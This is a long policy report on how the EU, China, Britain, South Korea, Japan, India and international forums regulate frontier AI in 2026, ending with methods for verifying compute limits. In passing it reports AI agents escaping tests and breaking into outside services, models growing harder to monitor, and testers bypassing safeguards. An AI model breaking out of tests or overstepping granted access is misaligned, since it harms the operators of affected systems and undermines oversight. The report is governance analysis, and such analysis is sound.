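The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss with a provider how it assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers available if they are not sufficient. Officials had been holding them for a year before August and planned to continue.

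Dialogue makes sense for a new regulator that still has a lot to learn about the models. But outsiders cannot see what a company has promised, and Christoph warns that if the talks produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office does not want a confrontation. It would help if the Commission used its power to make promises binding.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected those models from theft, how much access they gave outside testers and how they monitored use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some developers received no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission.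 Separately, officials asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a summary of their training data.

On 11 September, after several developers' agents had broken into outside systems during tests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order". According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), he added that the act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

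In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more details, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Officials also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

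The clearest apparent breach of the act is OpenAI's failure to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A missing report should be much easier to prove than a failure to reduce risk adequately. The timing complicates enforcement, because the duty to report already applied in May but the Commission's power to punish a breach began only in August.

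### Does the act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the act does not cover their tests, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press think this exemption covers the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is a product law centred on the moment of sale, so it is unclear how the office's powers apply to unreleased models.

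The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that providers have to assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. This reading better fits the purpose of the extra duties, since a provider can hardly reduce a powerful model's risks if it only starts on the day of release. OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face break-in under the act also fits this reading, although the company may have reported it as a precaution without accepting that it had to. A court may eventually have to decide which reading is correct.

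Even if the Commission is right, a market withdrawal does little about a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also notes that a provider can say it has shut a model down and is now using another. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict models' access to the internet until the provider has fixed the safety problem. That would address the cause of the break-ins more directly than a recall, and would resemble the order California is seeking from a court.

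### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Virkkunen said in a parliamentary answer that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Anthropic's autumn reorganisation moved more people to safety work than the two teams have combined.

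The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people between them. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

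The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel, including Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research. If the panel formally alerts the AI Office to a systemic risk, the office can open an evaluation. This gives panel members a more direct route to enforcement than those in the American consortium or the UN panel have, although the Commission still decides what to do. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models that escape control and on AI that improves itself.

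It may be harder to find people to carry out the evaluations, because few testers are qualified and many of those gained their experience working for developers. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with a provider during at least the previous twelve months. The rule is sensible, but it could exclude some of the best-qualified testers.

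### The Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to take effect. It did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models or the date those powers start.

| Rule | Earlier date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
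| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The new ban covers "nudifier" apps, and it covers general systems without reasonable safeguards if people will foreseeably use them to make such images. In January the Commission had opened an investigation of X, Musk's social network, over sexual images made with its AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Commission had to use a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

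The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that run on their provider's own model, and of AI built into very large platforms and search engines. The office would therefore supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise a small company's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. Exceptions include AI for policing, border control and the courts, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office can inspect companies' premises, accept binding commitments and impose penalties that grow until a company complies. It can also recover its costs when it establishes a breach, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

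The European Commission says that central oversight will reduce fragmentation for developers. The EU has reason to want this, because critics have accused some national authorities of enforcing its privacy law slowly and inconsistently. But central oversight also means more work for a small office.

The postponement came mainly because the technical standards were late. Companies use these standards to work out what a general duty, such as ensuring good data, means for their product. Without them, a careful company could spend a lot of money and still fail to comply. Industry had also pressed for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause that would have covered general-purpose models as well.

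Virkkunen herself had opposed a delay as late as September 2025, warning that it could undermine legal certainty (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Companies that had prepared on time gained nothing from the delay. More than 100 campaign groups and unions called the wider package of digital reforms, which also affected privacy law, a historic rollback of people's rights.

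The late standards justify some delay, but the exemption for older systems is harder to defend. A hiring tool that goes on sale before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies it later. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to sell systems that may never have to comply. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

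The companies that wanted a general pause got only a partial one. The rules for frontier models, which AI researchers had helped to write, stayed on schedule, but protections for job applicants and borrowers were delayed.

### How close the EU is to enforcing the act

The duties on frontier developers are binding, and parts of the act already affect what companies do. OpenAI wrote a governance framework partly to meet its European duties, and it reported the Hugging Face break-in. The requests for information are a use of legal power, but they do not yet amount to enforcement of the safety duties. The AI Office has announced no evaluation, corrective order, withdrawal or fine, so Regnier's description of the act as "fully enforced" was premature.

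Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to go further. It opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023, within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and did not fine the company until December 2025. A case over safety under the AI Act could be just as slow, especially if OpenAI or Anthropic disputes whether the act covers testing. The models that officials are asking about now may be obsolete by the time the Commission issues a fine, so evaluations and interim measures matter more for AI companies than for a social network.

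American pressure could also slow the Commission down. After the Google fine, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". In November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Russell urged EU leaders to use every stage of enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims itself, such as those about test results or how much computing power a model used. Even some basic checks on many models will have to wait, because models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

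## China, the United Kingdom, other states and international agreements

Chinese regulators have punished far more AI providers than the European Commission has, though mostly over the content their products generate. Britain has focused on testing frontier models, but no British law requires a developer to submit its models for testing.

### China's binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their services from producing content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state or promotes ethnic hatred. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider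 must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm.

A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, sets out the assessment. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. The provider asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing all political questions. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025.

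Since September 2025, China has also required providers to label AI-made text, images, sound and video. People can see or hear one label, and another is hidden in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it, or when they suspect that unlabelled content came from AI.

The April 2023 draft of the measures included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final text dropped them and relies on penalties in older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Regulators can still suspend a service, and in 2024 officials in Chongqing suspended an AI writing service for 15 days over banned content. In June 2025 the CAC said that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content. These are the regulator's own totals, and they don't show how many cases were serious.

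The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They would therefore not require a Chinese company to assess the danger or report an escape if it tested hacking agents internally, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### China's guidance on severe risks

China deals with catastrophic risks almost entirely through voluntary texts. The technical document on assessments tells providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons. But these dangers are not among the 31 risks in the required test.

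A Chinese national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. The second version, from September 2025, covers the loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends grading risks by severity and includes guidance for developers on how to respond, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had published a full safety framework by mid-2026.

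A comprehensive AI law could have made some of this guidance binding. China's cabinet listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving its monitoring of AI risks but sets no specific requirements for frontier developers.

### How Chinese scientists reach officials

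Chinese scientists rarely campaign against government policy in public, but they have several official ways to reach the leadership. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, invites specialists to lecture at its study sessions. The computer scientist Gao Wen spoke to it about AI in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, who works on computer vision, did so in April 2025. At that session, Xi Jinping called for systems that give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Researchers also sit on the committees that write standards and on a national expert committee on AI governance, which published ethical principles in 2019.

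Some Chinese scientists have also joined foreign colleagues in calling for limits on AI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, signed a joint statement with Bengio, Hinton and other scientists in Beijing in March 2024. It proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety.

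The sequence suggests influence but doesn't prove it, since officials had already regulated AI for two years and had their own reasons to want control over it. The party does not publish its internal drafts, so outsiders cannot compare the text before and after the scientists' advice. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces the term "deep synthesis" to the technology company Tencent. The company wanted a more neutral word for deepfakes and similar content, and Chinese regulators adopted it. The scientists' influence appears most clearly in the voluntary guidance, which describes dangers that closely match those in their statements. Their concerns about losing control of AI have not yet led to a comparable binding rule.

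### What Britain tests, and on what terms

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs researchers to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether they can act without human control, and whether their safeguards are weak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined. The safeguards were improving, however. The time experts needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

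AISI depends on developers' consent to test their models. At the first AI safety summit in 2023, companies agreed to let the institute test new models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that, within months, a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to get access to some of these models. Access then improved. In May 2026, Westminster Brief quoted a minister as saying that the institute had worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic on Mythos.

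That September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. It then emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, relays reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

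A decision in Washington can end British testers' access to a model even when the company is willing to cooperate. A British law could not bind the American government, but it could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a legal reason to insist that testing go ahead.

Parliament has even less access. In November its Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's study of how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic refused on 4 December, again because the redacted evidence could help its competitors. In the company's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking to see the report in confidence by 11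 December. Byrne (2026) wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

### The frontier AI bill

The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* reports that ministers agreed AI needed its own legislation, said they would consult on it "shortly", and planned to give AISI a basis in law. For other uses of AI, they relied on existing regulators, many of which lacked the money, powers or technical staff for the task, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

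More than two years after the election, there is still no such law. In autumn 2026 Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated the law. Developers can train on material they own or have licensed, and copyright owners usually have to sue to enforce their rights. Even a complete ban on training in Britain would not affect models from abroad, which are the ones AISI tests.

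The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework. The government has no legal right of access to models, no power to stop a deployment and no compulsory system for reporting AI incidents. The committee's proposals include specific laws on known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. The committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator. If the institute's testers decide that a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees, the developer can still release it.

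Ministers are considering a smaller change: whether a cyber security bill that covers essential services such as hospitals and energy could also help officials learn of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That could fill a gap in California's law, but the government has not settled the details.

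British officials also have to manage conflicts of interest. In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) why Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a global lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a global agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and will host its summit in Manchester that November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

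- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham said his view that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement came from conversations with AISI and the heads of AI laboratories. AISI's directors had written to him the day before, warning that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had the letter published.

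Burnham had already told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, so the letter cannot have inspired the plan. But it may have made him act with more urgency, and it gave him expert support he could show to Parliament. The institute will have more direct influence over the plan's content, because its researchers will write the first draft of the proposed international standards. It is due to publish details of them before the G20 meets in Miami.

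The four guardrails do not yet include a capability threshold, an inspector or a penalty. American opposition is a bigger obstacle. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that, hours before Burnham's UN speech, Trump told the same assembly he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026) records that an MP asked whether ministers had discussed with Washington giving the US government power to halt AI development temporarily. The answer mentioned regular talks about AI and a G7 meeting, but did not say that they had discussed that power.

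### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea has gone further than Britain in legislating on AI, although its penalties are small. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and lending. Developers of models that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, the same threshold as in California, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea.

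| | Main approach | Who checks | Maximum fine under the AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** | Binding duties for generative AI, high-impact uses and the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| **Japan** | Promotion of AI, with a duty on companies to cooperate with government policy | Government can investigate and give advice | None |
| **India** | Voluntary guidelines, plus binding rules on synthetic content | Existing regulators | No AI law |

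The South Korean ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company can be fined directly for failing to tell users about generative AI, but for failing to reduce a model's risks only if it then ignores such an order. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year while companies adapt, so the penalties were still untested in early December 2026. A $20,000 fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but an order to stop would matter much more if the ministry were willing to issue one.

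Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, created a headquarters for AI strategy under the prime minister. If AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate and advise the company responsible. Japan relies on companies' concern for their reputation and on older laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. This approach puts little burden on careful companies, but it gives officials few options with a developer that doesn't mind bad publicity.

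India published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, an AI researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the committee that drafted them. He was well placed to propose binding rules, but the committee advised using existing laws for now rather than passing a separate AI law. It also recommended setting up an expert committee and an AI safety institute. In February 2026, India did make rules for platforms that require labels on synthetic content and fast removal of unlawful posts. Like China, it moved to regulate deepfakes sooner than dangerous AI capabilities.

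### From safety summits to impact summits

Governments have met at four large AI summits since 2023, and severe risks have gradually lost their central place.

- **Bletchley Park, November 2023.** Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".
- **Seoul, May 2024.** The agenda added innovation and inclusion to safety. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China did not sign that agreement.
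- **Paris, February 2025.** France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and emphasised investment, jobs and energy use. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain said the statement did not do enough on global governance and national security.
- **New Delhi, February 2026.** India chose the name AI Impact Summit and concentrated on access to AI and its uses in developing countries. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, supported a voluntary declaration.

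The later hosts had good reasons to widen the agenda. Most countries have no frontier developer, and many are more worried about being left out of AI's benefits than about a laboratory losing control of a model. Broader participation also gave the meetings more legitimacy. But the shared thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul, due by the Paris summit, never appeared. More than 80 governments with different priorities are unlikely to agree on a text that specifies when a company must stop.

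The summits' most durable result for researchers is a network of government testing bodies, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members, including the American and British institutes, have run joint tests to find out why different teams get different results from the same model. Any later agreement based on test results would need such tests, because states would otherwise dispute the scores.

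### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The convention requires parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people can challenge decisions that harm them.

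Countries that sign the convention must also ratify it to be bound by it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. No signatory had ratified it by the end of 2025.

Even once it is in force, the convention will probably do little about frontier AI. It exempts national security and defence, and most research on systems that are not yet in use. Each party can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. A conference of the parties will discuss how countries are carrying out the convention, but it cannot fine them.

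### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a limit on AI development would have to cover both countries. Their governments first held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed on a larger scale during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two official announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident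 or sets a deadline for reporting one. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way. The governments had announced no limits on AI by early December.

A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country attacks a hospital in the other, officials could explain that nobody ordered the attack, before the other country retaliates. This works without inspections because both governments want to avoid a war that started by mistake. A promise to slow down AI development would need inspections, since each side would gain by cheating.

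### What a pacing agreement would have to verify

A pacing agreement would restrain states only if each knew where the other's advanced chips are, what they are being used for, and whether secret facilities exist. Each state would also have to detect violations early enough to respond.

Training a very large model is difficult to hide. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and in practice manages perhaps 40% of that during training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore take

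10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 30,000 of these chips would need more than three months and around 40 megawatts of power. Newer chips reduce the number required, but the buildings, power lines and purchases would still leave traces.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, describes ten ways to check whether states comply with such agreements. Some need no cooperation from the state being checked, such as satellite images, energy data, customs records and reports from whistleblowers. Others need its permission, such as inspections of data centres and chip factories, or chips that report their own location. No single method is reliable. A state could hide a data centre inside an ordinary industrial site, but it would be harder to also hide the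 chip purchases and silence every employee.

Finding the chips doesn't show what they are computing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a record of each large training run, including the data and the settings.
3. Inspectors take snapshots from a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the run, to check that the snapshots match the record.
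4. Governments track the sale of advanced chips, so that nobody can build up a large secret supply.

Inspectors could then check whether a run stayed within an agreed limit, ideally without taking away the model or its data. But chips already in use would need new software or hardware, and a state would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six overlapping approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and interviews with staff. If one approach fails, another may still detect the violation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

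A ceiling on training computation is the easiest rule to verify, but negotiators would have to keep lowering it as better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a much stricter treaty, which would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The treaty would make cheating harder, but it would also bring universities and many ordinary companies under international inspection.

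Amodei's proposed waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build its successor would be harder to check. The chips that answer customers' questions can also write code for the company's researchers, and the two jobs look much the same from outside. Inspectors would probably need the company's internal records of who used the model and for what. Anthropic would not give a committee of the British Parliament a full report on this, so it would presumably be even more reluctant to show such records to Chinese inspectors. Methods that confirm compliance without revealing the data would help. This is one reason the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted governments to start building the tools before agreeing on any limit.

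Detection also has to be fast. If the leading developers are only a few months apart, a violation that goes undetected for six months may give the cheater a lasting advantage. The other parties also need to be able to impose a serious penalty. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. States could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips, since very few companies can make them, but the United States already limits their sale to China and so has less left to threaten.
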